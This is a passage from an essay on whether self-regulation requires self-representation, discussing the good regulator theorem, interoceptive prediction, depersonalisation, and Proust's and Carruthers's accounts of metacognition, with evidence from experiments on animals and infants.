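A hypothetical shore animal can be full, hungry or starved. The tide alternates between in and out at every step and brings food only when it is in. When the animal is full it rests, and by the next step it is hungry. When it is hungry it forages, which fills it if the tide is in and leaves it starved if the tide is out. The good set contains every combination of animal state and tide in which the animal has not starved. An animal that is full while the tide is out will be hungry when the tide comes in and full again when it goes out, so these two combinations form a regulating set. An animal that is full while the tide is in starves two steps later.

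Virgo and colleagues say that an agent has a model if an observer can consistently attribute beliefs to it. The observer assigns to each state of the agent the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. These beliefs must change as a reasoner's would, so after each action and sensation the new set must include every state that could have followed from the old one, although the agent may forget details. The regulating set provides such beliefs. For example, the shore animal is hungry only when the tide is in, so an observer can interpret its hunger as the belief that the tide is in.

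The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs about its environment, and as having goals that are satisfied in every situation it believes possible. The theorem does not require the regulator to be the simplest one or to observe everything.

The theorem also applies when the good set concerns the agent's own states. The shore animal, for example, keeps itself fed and does nothing to the tide. Virgo and colleagues draw from this what they call an informal corollary, that anything that regulates itself well has to model its surroundings. This is nearly the opposite of what the 1970 title suggests about self-regulation, since the animal's beliefs are all about the tide rather than itself.

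Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state and holds the door open by staying where it is, yet the theorem allows an observer to interpret that state as a permanent belief that all is well. A detective's states change with every clue, so interpreting them as beliefs is much more informative. Virgo and colleagues think many agents fall between these extremes, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is.

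In their view, the observer also chooses where the agent ends and what its goal is. If only the observer's choice settled these, regulation in this sense would give the system neither a boundary nor norms of its own. One possible remedy they mention is to define the good set as the states in which the system still exists. That would connect the theorem to the metabolic norms of the previous section, but they have not worked it out.

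If an observer treats an animal's brain as the agent, the rest of the body is part of the environment. The theorem then implies that a brain that keeps the body within bounds can be interpreted as having beliefs about that body. So whether the animal counts as modelling itself or its surroundings depends partly on where the observer places the boundary between agent and environment.

### The algorithmic regulator

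Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with compressibility. A recording of the temperature in an unheated room follows the weather and takes a long time to describe. With a thermostat running, the temperature moves up and down within a narrow band, and a short description is enough. Ruffini measures the length of a description by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the recording. The regulator is good if switching it on makes the recording simpler. The size of the improvement is the gap Δ:

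Δ = *K*(recording with regulator off) − *K*(recording with regulator on)

Ruffini treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as programs too. They share information if one program that describes both is shorter than two separate ones. The number of bits saved is *M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*), and the regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if *M* is greater than zero. The main theorem limits how probable any particular pair of world and regulator can be, given the recording *x* and the complexity of the recording with the regulator off:

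P(*W*, *R* | *x*) ≤ C × 2^(*M* − Δ)

C is a constant, and the probabilities favour short programs over long ones. If the gap is 100 bits, the limit for a pair that shares 90 bits is about a thousandth of the limit for a pair that shares 100. Ruffini concludes that a large gap is strong evidence of shared information. But the inequality limits the probability of each pair separately, and the conclusion concerns all the pairs that share little information. If there are enough of these pairs, their combined probability could be large.

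Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so Ruffini suggests compressing both recordings with a program such as gzip and comparing the compressed lengths. An on/off thermostat would probably pass this test. But it would not satisfy control theory's stricter internal model principle, which requires a regulator that exactly cancels a class of disturbances to contain a working copy of the process that generates them.

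Ruffini makes no claim about self-models, and shared information would be a poor basis for such a claim. Shared information is symmetrical, so the room contains as much information about the thermostat as the thermostat does about the room. Representation runs in one direction, as when a portrait represents its sitter. When one part of an organism regulates another, the two may well share information, but this does not make either one a representation of the whole organism.

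None of these results shows that self-regulation requires self-representation, though some systems may still regulate themselves by means of a self-model. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) suggests how a model might come to concern regulation itself. It adds a second-order observer that supervises the feedback loop and continually evaluates how well the loop is working. Some neuroscientists and philosophers have proposed that the human brain contains something similar.

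### Regulating the body by predicting it

Interoception is the sensing of what happens inside the body, such as hunger, breathing and heartbeat. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) propose that the brain regulates the body by predicting interoceptive signals. These predictions are patterns of nerve activity that encode probabilities, and a person need not be conscious of them.

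Suppose someone's blood sugar falls. Higher regions of her brain are already sending predictions of the signals that a body with normal blood sugar would produce. Lower regions compare these predictions with the signals that arrive and pass the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction, which amounts to perceiving that blood sugar is low. It can also keep the prediction and change the body until the signals match. A reflex may release stored glucose, or she may cook and eat a meal.

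Which of these happens depends on precision, the confidence the brain places in a signal or prediction. If the brain treats the body's error signals as precise, they drive the reflex. If it temporarily lowers their precision, she can tolerate the low blood sugar long enough to cook.

In this theory, some predictions about the body work as targets. When they fail, the body changes to match them, whereas an ordinary forecast should be revised when it turns out wrong. The heating system of the first section had a target of 20 degrees and a separate prediction of when the room would reach it. Seth and Friston combine the two. This makes the theory simpler, but it also makes it harder to say what it means for the brain to be wrong about the body. When a feverish person's temperature differs from the predicted one, the theory alone does not determine which of the two is wrong.

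The proposal gives a central role to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain. Seth and Friston place the front of the insula near the top of the hierarchy, where predictions originate, while the middle and back receive signals from the body. Part of their case is that the front regions lack a well-formed layer of the cells that usually receive incoming signals, which would suit an area that mainly sends predictions out. They acknowledged in 2016 that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking.

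*Interpreting Anxiety Disorders From the Perspective of Interoceptive Computational Models* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reviews later evidence from animal experiments. In mice, regions of the insula that encode hunger and thirst update their predictions of satiety when cues show that food or water is available. Certain thirst neurons combine sensations in the mouth with the current state of the blood to forecast the body's fluid balance while the animal is still drinking. These findings support the claim that brains anticipate bodily states, but they do not show that this anticipation gives a mouse any sense of itself.

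Studies of body ownership bear more directly on the self. In the rubber hand illusion, a person feels that a fake hand is her own, usually because she sees someone stroke it while she feels matching strokes on her real hand. Seth and Friston report that experimenters can also induce such illusions by making a virtual hand or body flash in time with the participant's heartbeat. So signals from inside the body influence what a person takes her body to be.

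Sensitivity to these signals starts early. Musculus, Tünte and colleagues (2021), in *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception*, describe an experiment in which five-month-old infants watched images that moved either in time with their own heartbeats or out of time. The infants looked significantly longer at the out-of-time images, and the size of this difference correlated with a brain response to the heartbeat. They could evidently detect a match between what they saw and a rhythm in their own bodies. They need not have recognised the rhythm as theirs to do this, since no one else's heartbeat reaches an infant's brain by the same route.

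In this theory, the self-model develops together with regulation rather than arising from it alone. A newborn needs some predictions to regulate its body at all, and these presumably come from evolution. Experience then refines them. Musculus and colleagues point out that infants also depend on caregivers to satisfy needs such as hunger, which means that much of what they learn about their own bodies comes from regulation by other people.

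### A model of one's own control

Some regulation happens before anything goes wrong. Conant and Ashby describe a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Biologists call such anticipatory regulation allostasis. In *Losing Ourselves*, Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020) argue that the sense of self comes from the brain's estimate of how well it can carry out allostasis. They call this the allostatic control model.

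They summarise the model's two components as what the system wants and what it can do. The wants begin with the body's basic requirements, such as a steady temperature, and later include learned goals, such as keeping one's place in a social group. The system estimates what it can do by comparing the result of each action with what it expected. From many such comparisons, it learns what its actions can bring about, both within a second and over months.

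Deane and colleagues connect this estimate to feelings. In their model, whether a feeling is good or bad depends on how quickly errors shrink compared with the expected rate. Suppose a violinist makes 40 mistakes in a new piece and expects to make only 30 after a week's practice. If she makes 37, she has improved more slowly than she expected and feels frustrated. If she had expected 39, she would be pleased with 37. According to the model, frustration lowers her confidence in what she is doing and prompts her to try something else, such as an easier piece.

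Failure at one piece seldom destroys a person's confidence in her life as a whole. In the model, higher levels of the hierarchy track longer periods and more varied situations, so their estimates change slowly. Deane and colleagues identify the sense of self with one of these high-level estimates. The idea resembles the "allostatic self-efficacy" of Klaas Enno Stephan and colleagues, who propose that a metacognitive layer monitors how well the brain can regulate the body. In their theory, a general belief that the brain does this poorly can turn fatigue into depression.

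Of these accounts, this one comes closest to the idea that a self emerges from regulation. The estimate exists only because the system regulates itself, it concerns that regulation, and it is fairly stable. But its stability is not the same as a person's sameness over time. Two people can have equally high estimates of their own control, and one person's estimate can collapse while she remains the same person.

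It is also unclear whether the estimate is about a self. Deane and colleagues write that in choosing an action, the system "implicitly infers itself" as able to produce the result. Many systems could be described more simply. A controller could record that commands of a certain type succeed eight times out of ten, and use that record to choose between commands, without representing whose commands they are. Deane and colleagues present their account as a theoretical proposal. The computational work they cite shows that a system can monitor its own confidence in this way, but not that such a system has a sense of self.

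### Mistaking the model for a self

If the brain's self-model has no self to represent, as Thomas Metzinger holds, then the widespread belief in selves needs explaining. *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière, 2018) discusses his explanation, whose main concept is transparency. A representation is transparent if the system that has it can access its content but not the fact that it is a representation. For example, someone dreaming of a room usually takes herself to be in it, whereas someone looking at a photograph of a room knows that it is a photograph.

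Metzinger holds that the conscious self-model is transparent in this way. The brain has no introspective access to the processing that produces the model, so the model's content appears as someone who is simply there rather than as a model, and the system identifies with that someone. Metzinger infers that a system could lack the experience of selfhood if it models the world but not itself, as many simple organisms may, or if it fully recognises its self-model as a model.

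Unusual experiences provide some support. In certain out-of-body experiences and dreams, people report having no body and being a point in space, while their bodies lie in bed. What a person identifies with seems to vary with the content of the model. However, Metzinger is cautious about such reports. He compares looking inward for a minimal self to opening a refrigerator to check whether the light is off, because the effort of paying attention adds a sense of being someone who is paying attention.

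A realist can accept almost all of this and identify the self with the system that regulates itself. Albert Newen suggests this view in his reply to Metzinger that someone who says they are hungry is talking about a living being, not a model. On the realist view, the self-model represents the organism but can get details wrong. A woman who dreams that she is a point in space is mistaken about her size and location, just as an old map can be wrong about a coastline that exists.

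Metzinger says that a system mistakes its self-model for a self, which helps the realist because it implies that there is a system making the mistake. That system has a body, the model helps keep the body alive, and errors in the model can harm it. The realist can reasonably call that system the self. Metzinger mainly argues against a substance that exists independently of the brain's processes, and a realist about organisms does not believe in that either. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "self" should name.

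Part of this disagreement is about more than words. Plants and bacteria also regulate themselves, but few realists would say they have selves in the sense that a person does. If the realist adds that an organism must represent itself as itself, then a self-model is part of what makes it a self, and regulation alone is not enough. Metzinger has to explain why a model that developed to serve one organism, and represents that organism fairly accurately, should count as having no subject.

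### Depersonalisation

If the sense of self comes from regulating the body, it should weaken when that regulation, or the brain's estimate of it, breaks down. This may happen in depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves, their bodies and often their surroundings, which can look flat. Many also report feeling emotionally numb. The symptoms last from moments to years and often accompany depression, anxiety disorders, addiction, brain injury or trauma.

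Deane and colleagues quote the writer Gracie Lofthouse, who was 15 and sitting on a train when she first felt that she did not exist. Her memories and feelings seemed to belong to someone else, as though she were "experiencing life in the third person".

Three explanations use interoceptive prediction. In an earlier account by Anil Seth and colleagues, people feel present in the world when the brain successfully predicts signals from inside the body, and the feeling fades when those predictions become too imprecise. The philosopher Philip Gerrans gives the self-model a larger role. As Deane and colleagues summarise his view, the brain uses a model of a self to explain the emotional changes it detects as a person deals with the world. For example, if a man meets his daughter at the airport and doesn't feel the expected rush of warmth, his brain has to explain why it is missing, and does so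 by generating the sense that he is not really present.

Deane and colleagues think these explanations account for the numbness but not the distress. Their explanation starts from a situation that a person can neither change nor escape, such as torture, which they describe as perhaps the most reliable trigger. Prediction errors keep growing whatever she does. Normally she would switch to another activity, but here every alternative fails too, and she cannot stop expecting her body to be safe and healthy. Eventually the system loses confidence in all its actions and no longer treats itself as a cause of what happens. Her feelings stop guiding her towards anything, because nothing seems worth doing, and the world looks flat.

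Deane and colleagues contrast depersonalisation with meditation. Experienced meditators also sometimes report losing the sense of self, but they describe it as peaceful. In focused attention meditation, a person who notices an itch watches it without scratching, and gradually learns that she can let the urge pass. Deane and colleagues conclude that meditators gain control, while people with depersonalisation lose it.

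This contrast explains the difference in mood, but it raises a problem for the allostatic control model. If the sense of self is an estimate of one's control, people who gain control should feel more like selves, not less. Deane and colleagues respond by borrowing Metzinger's idea of transparency. The meditator observes her urges arising without her doing anything, comes to see them as constructed, and stops identifying with them. That may be right, but then the sense of self depends on transparency as well as estimated control, and the two can change in opposite directions.

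The three explanations of depersonalisation are hard to tell apart by experiment. All of them link the condition to abnormal processing of signals from the body, so a weak insula response to emotional pictures would fit each one. It would also fit the older idea that the brain turns emotion down to protect a person from overwhelming pain, with the loss of self as a side effect. A scan taken after symptoms begin cannot show whether the numbness caused the detachment or resulted from it. Depression and anxiety, which often occur alongside depersonalisation, could produce some of the same differences.

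The concept of precision is also flexible enough to fit very different findings. Lin and colleagues attribute anxiety to predictions of threat that are too precise, while Seth and colleagues attribute depersonalisation to interoceptive predictions that are not precise enough. A person can have both conditions at once. The explanations are compatible if they concern different predictions, but to test them, researchers would have to measure the precision of each kind of prediction separately, preferably before and after the symptoms appear.

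People's descriptions of the condition also need careful interpretation. Metzinger thinks the self-model plausibly dissolves completely in severe cases. But a problem he raises about reports of selfless states in meditation also applies here. If no self was present during an episode, it is puzzling that someone remembers it as part of her own life.

Lofthouse remembers her episode of depersonalisation. She knew that she was the one on the train, and she could think of herself as herself even while she felt that she did not exist. Her body kept regulating its temperature and blood sugar. People with depersonalisation often find the condition devastating, so they still care about what happens to them, but they lose a feeling of being present and in control. Interoceptive prediction may well produce that feeling, but first-person thought can continue without the feeling and so must have some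 other source.

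## How a mind monitors its own states without representing them as its own

First-person thought might come from metacognition, a person's monitoring of her own mind. Someone trying to recall the name of her first teacher can often tell, before the name comes, whether it is worth trying further. She seems to know something about her own memory. But if she can know it only by thinking of the memory as hers, metacognition already requires self-representation and cannot explain how self-representation arises.

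### The case for metarepresentation

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided cognition into two levels. Remembering and learning happen at the object level. The meta-level contains a model of the object level, receives information from it (monitoring) and sends commands to it (control). The search for the teacher's name is part of the object level, and the estimate that it will succeed is made at the meta-level. One could naturally read this estimate as a thought about a thought, such as "I know this name". Higher-order theories of consciousness similarly claim that a mental state is conscious only if its owner represents it.

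The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice similarly proposed that a supervisory system takes over when habit is not enough, and that it has access to a representation of the organism's own intentions and abilities. Suppose a man means to drive to the dentist, but the first half of the route is also his way to work. To avoid ending up at the office, he has to keep the habit from overriding his intention. On Shallice's account, he can do this only if he represents the intention as his own.

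The philosopher Peter Carruthers has the most developed version of this view. He thinks people know their own minds through mindreading, the same ability they use to attribute beliefs and desires to others. In *Comparative Metacognition*, Carruthers and Williams (2019) add that controlling a process is not the same as thinking about it. Attention controls perception, for example, but it isn't usually called metacognition. They allow that a creature might represent its own uncertainty without having a concept of uncertainty, just as someone who sees a dark shape in a forest can think "that might be dangerous" without recognising a bear. But the creature would still have to represent the uncertainty in some way to count as metacognitive.

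Carruthers and Williams draw part of their evidence from child development. Mindreading appears in infancy and seems to be universal, while metacognition develops late, varies between cultures and is only weakly accurate even in adults. Because humans depend heavily on learning from others and negotiating with them, they argue, natural selection should have made us much better at monitoring our own thinking by now if our primate ancestors could already do it. This argument counts against an ancient ability to make judgements about one's own mind, but less against a simpler ability that guides decisions and is hard to put into words.

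### Recalling a name

Proust believes that a mind can monitor its own states without representing them as its own. In the short paper *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003), she argued that metacognition needs only "process-reflexivity", in which a system dedicated to one task uses quantitative cues to monitor its own internal feedback. By 2007 she had developed this idea into a control-loop model.

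Suppose the woman finds a photograph of her first teacher. The loop starts when she asks herself what his name was. Before she begins a full search, her memory makes a brief trial run, a simulated retrieval. This gives her feedback before it gives her a name, such as how quickly something comes to mind and how many candidates come up. She compares this feedback with a norm she has learned from earlier searches. If similar searches have usually succeeded, she has a feeling of knowing and goes on. If nothing more comes in the next minute, the feedback falls short of what she expected, the feeling fades and she gives up. If "Harris" comes to mind, another comparison makes the name feel right or wrong.

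None of these cues is about the teacher. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, borrows the psychologist Asher Koriat's idea that they are "vehicle information", or information about how a mental process is running rather than what the thoughts mean. In Koriat's theory, the person processes these cues unconsciously, but the resulting feeling is conscious, so she can consider it when deciding what to do.

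Proust divides the learned norm into a standard for the type of task, a standard for the particular attempt, and a criterion for deciding. If the woman recalls seven out of ten names she tries to remember, a well-calibrated confidence in her memory for names is 70%. She may recall nine out of ten when something quickly starts to come to mind and three out of ten when nothing does, so her confidence should differ between those cases. Whether a 30% chance is worth the effort depends on the stakes. She may give up when looking at the photograph but keep trying if the teacher is walking towards her at a party.

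She can adjust the norm without anyone telling her whether she was right. In models of internal reinforcement, the learning signal is the difference between her present confidence and a running average based on how earlier attempts turned out:

confidence prediction error = present confidence − expected confidence

If the expected confidence is 0.7 and the present confidence is 0.9, the error is +0.2. Over many attempts, her memory retains the cues that have reliably accompanied success.

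This loop has the same parts as the elaborate heating system in the first section, but its command and feedback both concern the system's own activity.

### Reflexivity without a concept of self

Proust borrows the idea of causal contiguity from the philosopher Hugh Mellor to explain why the woman's doubt concerns only her own memory. Mellor argued that a belief such as "I am facing food now" is about the believer and the present moment because it directly causes the believer to act, there and then. A hungry dog eats when it believes there is food in front of it. The belief concerns that dog because it makes that dog eat, and the dog doesn't need an inner "I", just as Perry didn't when he reached for his beer. Proust applies this to mental activity. The query sets off a search in the system that issued it, and the feedback returns to that same system, so the woman's doubt can stop only her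 own search.

The command and the monitoring must share their content for the doubt to concern this search rather than some other process in her head. Contiguity does not explain that connection. The query is for the teacher's name, and it also determines what counts as success. If the headmaster's name comes up instead, she can reject it only because the query is still available for comparison.

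Proust calls a loop that meets both conditions "procedurally reflexive". The loop refers to the system by acting on it, and no part of the loop represents anything as "my memory" or "I". Similarly, a person can scratch an itch without first working out who is itching. A memory system that gets feedback from only one memory needs no representation of whose memory it is, just as the bacterium needed none for its one metabolism.

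Contiguity is also too weak a condition because it can arise by accident. A man's snoring may wake him up, and a badly placed heater may scorch its own cable, but neither system is monitoring itself. Proust therefore adds that the system must have the function of affecting itself, meaning that it does so because this has been useful. The woman's query exists to change what she has in mind, but the man's snoring doesn't exist to wake him. Having a function also makes error possible, since a search that never turns up the right name fails to do what it is for. But reflexivity then depends on where functions come from, which is disputed. If Millikan is right that they come from the history of a lineage, a loop's self-reference also depends partly on that history.

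### Between first and second order

Proust supports her distinction between metacognition and metarepresentation by pointing out that metarepresentations can contain others without limit, as in "Anna thinks that Ben believes that she is angry". A metacognitive feeling, such as the feeling that a name is about to come, doesn't combine with itself in this way.

Metarepresentations can also be used in inferences on any subject, whereas a feeling of knowing guides little beyond the search that produced it. If the woman thinks "I believe that the bank is shut", for example, she can infer that she has at least one belief about banks, or that her husband, who trusts her, will not go there today.

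Finally, a metarepresentation can be true whether or not the belief it describes is true. "Ben believes that the bank is shut" can be true even when the bank is open, and someone who reports Ben's belief need not have any opinion about the bank. The woman cannot stay detached from her memory search, because she has to start searching to get any feedback. As Proust told the interviewer Richard Marshall, attributing a state of mind to someone requires no such engagement. Proust also described an illusion in which people tend to judge sentences more likely to be true when the type is large and easy to read, and correcting them helps only for a while. This is easier to explain if they rely on a feeling of ease than if they apply a theory of their own minds.

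Because of these contrasts, Proust places metacognition at "level 1.5", between first-order thought about the world and second-order thought about thinking. Metacognition provides feedback on how the thinking is going without representing it as thinking.

Langland-Hassan doubts that this intermediate level is stable. In the model Proust favours, one mechanism gathers evidence for each possible answer, and a second adjusts how much evidence is needed before acting, based on past successes and failures. The model is computational, so in principle a system without neurons could run it. Langland-Hassan concludes that, contrary to Proust's view, the second mechanism cannot represent neural properties, and that it more likely represents the content of the first. Proust has a reasonable reply, because the speed of a search and the number of candidates are properties of the processing that a computer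 could share with a brain. They are neither neural nor part of what the search is about.

### A dolphin, two monkeys and some pigeons

If metacognition requires mindreading, animals that cannot attribute beliefs should not be able to monitor their own perception or memory. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues tested this with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. Half the tones he heard were at exactly 2,100 Hz and required one response, and the rest were between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz and required another. A third response let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) reports that Natua could tell the two kinds of tone apart down to a difference of about 20 Hz, and that he skipped most often near 2,085 Hz, where he was likely to make mistakes. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw.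 Observers who did not know the pitch rated how hesitant this behaviour was, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch as his skipping did.

Natua might simply have learned to avoid tones that seldom earned him a reward. Smith and colleagues reply that 2,085 Hz is too close to 2,100 Hz for him to have heard it as a separate kind of tone, especially with about a minute between tones. He therefore probably did not learn to avoid a particular pitch. But he could still have learned to skip in response to some internal state that such tones produced in him, since skipping brought him an easy trial.

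In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton published an experiment that removed the difficult stimulus. Two rhesus monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from four pictures. On two thirds of the trials, each monkey could take or decline the test, but had to choose before the four pictures appeared. On the other third, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, so they were evidently declining when their memory was poor.

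The monkeys could have used the length of the wait to decide whether to take the test, since they forget more over longer waits. Hampton therefore included blank trials with the usual wait but no picture at the start. The monkeys declined the test far more often on these than on ordinary trials of the same length. Sometimes they took the test even after a long wait, and then they usually did well.

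Pigeons had done much worse on a similar memory task that Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth gave them in 1999, with a safe option that gave a smaller but certain reward. When the pigeons had to decide before they saw the test, they were no more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. So memory and a desire for food are not enough to produce the ability, and researchers could ask which species have it.

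### Later experiments

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace let rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. It next chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing if wrong, while the low-confidence icon always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

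Rhesus monkeys can also judge their memory for sequences. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), the monkeys found it harder to remember the order of two pictures when few other pictures had appeared between them, and they declined these tests most often. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review from December 2024, finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories, and no significant differences between the species of great ape. Hampton (2019) is more guarded, calling monkeys "sometimes metacognitive", but thinks they base some of this metacognition on private mental states.

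The evidence on rats is mixed. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported that rats judging whether a burst of noise was short or long tended to decline the test when the duration was hard to classify. But Crystal and Foote (2009) concluded in *Metacognition in Animals* that simpler mechanisms could account for the data from all the existing methods.

In a study published in 2008, Adam Kepecs and his colleagues gave rats a different task and recorded from their neurons. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours and indicated which was stronger. Any reward came several seconds later, and while waiting the rat could abandon the trial and start again. Even when the mixture was the same, the rats' willingness to wait differed between correct choices and errors. According to Proust, the activity of about 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted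 the outcome and tracked accuracy rather than expected reward. In the blog post *Metacognition*, she takes findings on animals to suggest that brains have separate systems for evaluating confidence and for evaluating reward and risk.

The rats cannot have been responding only to the mixture, since it was the same in both cases. But smell is noisy, so a mixture that is 55% lemon may smell clearly of lemon at one moment and like an even blend at another. A rat would make more errors when the odour seemed balanced, and could be less willing to wait then. It would be responding to how the odour seemed, without monitoring its own decision in any richer sense.

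Infants provide a comparison because they cannot yet report on their own minds. Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider let children aged 12 and 18 months watch someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, each child pointed to a box and searched it, but could not reach the toy because it was in a hidden pocket. How long a child searched depended on both the delay and whether the choice was right. Proust thinks this shows confidence and not just a memory that fades with time. But at any delay some memories are stronger than others, and the stronger ones will produce both correct choices and longer searches.

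Older children show a gap between what guides their behavior and what they can report. In an experiment by Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian, children of three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their explicit ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident faces after correct answers.

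### Having a memory or monitoring it

Some psychologists explain the animals' choices by reward alone. In their models, each internal state, such as hearing a tone as fairly high, becomes linked to whichever response has earned the most reward. Near the threshold, both ordinary responses have often failed, so the animal learns to skip the trial by using the "uncertainty response". But monkeys continue to use this response when rewards come only after a batch of trials, and they transfer it to new tasks. Smith and colleagues also object that these models would fit the behaviour of a person who was aware of being uncertain. This shows that a good fit doesn't rule out awareness, but it isn't evidence that the animals are aware of their uncertainty.

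Carruthers accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions and do not just follow associations, but he thinks they do this by estimating risk. In his view, a monkey facing a difficult choice imagines each option, expects a boring time-out from both ordinary responses, and finds skipping more attractive. Carruthers and Williams support this with evidence from capuchin monkeys, which at first did not skip difficult trials. Carruthers had suggested that capuchins were less sensitive to risk. With two options, a guess succeeds half the time, so guessing isn't very risky. When experimenters raised the number of options to six, guesses succeeded less than 20% of the time, and capuchins began to skip when it was useful.

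They explain Hampton's results in a similar way. A monkey that still remembers the picture expects to do well and takes the test, while one that has forgotten it does not. This requires the monkey "to have a memory, not to monitor its memory". They point out that having a memory just means acting differently when one has it.

Carruthers proposes that animals looking for information have an attitude of "basic questioning", whose content is a question about the world. A bird that has hidden food searches its memory for the place, finds nothing, and enters a state with the content "where the food is", which sends it out to look. The bird's ignorance triggers this state, but the bird doesn't represent its ignorance. Pigeons and monkeys will accept a smaller reward to find out a few seconds early whether it is coming, so answering such questions can have value in itself.

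Proust agrees with much of this, including that animals do not represent their knowledge as knowledge. She asks how the bird detects that something is missing. If it only registers that it knows or doesn't know, Carruthers may be able to explain its questioning without monitoring. But if it measures how uncertain it is and compares the result with a threshold, then basic questioning contains the loop that she calls procedural metacognition. She also cites an experiment in which rhesus monkeys accumulated tokens that they would lose if they made a mistake. They could cash the tokens in before answering, though this meant a delay. They did so mostly when they were uncertain, and so combined their confidence with what they stood to lose. Carruthers could describe this too as an estimate of risk.

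Metacognitive illusions are harder for Carruthers to explain. Beran and Friedlein's *Monkey Judgments of Memory* discusses a 2017 experiment by Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues in which rhesus monkeys bet more on remembering pictures that were easy to see, although they remembered those pictures no better than others. If the monkeys had been responding only to whether they still had the memory, the ease of seeing should have made no difference. They seem to have used ease as a cue to success, as people do when they expect to remember words in large type better. Carruthers could still reply that ease distorted the monkeys' estimate of the risk. But then the estimate depends on how the monkey's own processing is going, which is close to what Proust claims.

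Josef Perner resists this last step by suggesting, as Langland-Hassan explains, that the animal judges the trial to be difficult rather than judging itself to be uncertain. Difficulty depends on the animal's abilities, just as a room's comfort depends on the person in it, but "this room is hot" doesn't count as a thought about one's own mind. Proust's own description of the feelings supports Perner, since she says that people experience them more as "this is difficult" or "this looks correct" than as facts about themselves.

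Toby Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults two tasks, one modelled on the animal experiments and another in which they stated their confidence in words. Carruthers and Williams report that performance on the two tasks was almost completely uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the animal-style task but worse on the verbal one, and only the verbal task was related to mindreading. This supports Carruthers's view that explicit judgements about oneself draw on mindreading. It's less clear that it supports a first-order reading of the animal-style task, because Proust also expects the two abilities to be separate. But such a weak correlation is awkward for Proust, who says that people can normally report on their metacognitive feelings. If their verbal judgements drew on the same feelings that guide their choices, the two scores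 should have been at least somewhat related.

Carruthers also worries that the concept of procedural metacognition would cover too much. The brain predicts and corrects every arm movement, so even swatting a fly would count as metacognitive. Proust replies that metacognition belongs to the whole agent and serves a goal of getting information. Someone at the edge of a stream who wonders "can I jump?" is asking about their ability to act, not whether they know enough to jump. She adds that metacognition works through conscious feelings that the agent can follow or ignore, whereas the brain corrects arm movements automatically. This distinction is reasonable for humans, but applying it to animals requires evidence that they have such feelings, and Proust's evidence is indirect. She argues that an animal weighing confidence against reward needs a common scale to compare them, that feelings provide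 one, and that the brain areas involved are similar to ours. But a system could put confidence and reward on a common scale without feeling anything.

Even the requirement that the cues be private is hard to apply. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an animal wavering between two options can feel its own movements, while an observer can see them. If wavering contributes to the animal's sense of difficulty, as it seems to in people, the animal monitors its own state partly through its body.

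Proust and Carruthers disagree about whether creatures that cannot yet think about themselves monitor their own thinking. Their disagreement matters less for the origin of the self than for the definition of metacognition, because both hold that such creatures can regulate what they know. On Carruthers's account, too, a bird that cannot remember where its food is changes what it knows by going to look, without representing itself or its ignorance.

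### What monitoring contributes to a self

Monitoring brings in a kind of norm that the cell discussed earlier did not have. A bacterium's states go well or badly depending on whether it survives, but a memory search can go wrong even when nothing depends on it. If the woman decides that the teacher was called Harris when his name was Harrison, she has made a mistake, even if she never sees him again. Proust told Marshall that someone trying to remember a name has to be sensitive to accuracy but need not represent it as a requirement. How useful the name is may determine whether she tries to remember it, but not what counts as remembering it. Because this norm is part of trying to remember, nobody has to set it as the householder set the thermostat, and it applies to anyone who tries, not especially to her.

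Causal contiguity guarantees that a system monitors its own search only if the command and the feedback already belong to one system. The loop therefore does not produce the system's boundary. In animals, the body and its nerves connect the command and the feedback within one system.

The theorists go furthest beyond their evidence when they make claims about access to oneself. Smith and colleagues compare Natua to someone in the shower who suddenly thinks "I don't know if the phone is ringing", and they find the "I" significant. But that person already has the word "I", and could just as well think "Is that the phone?" Nothing Natua did requires more than that. Proust herself describes the basic consciousness of infants and animals as made up of "I thoughts", as opposed to thoughts "about me". Part of her evidence is that the human brain's responses to the heartbeat vary with how closely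 a person's spontaneous thoughts relate to that person. These experiments involved people who could already think about themselves, so they cannot show that an animal without that ability has "I" thoughts of any kind. Procedural reflexivity doesn't need such thoughts either, because it works by wiring.

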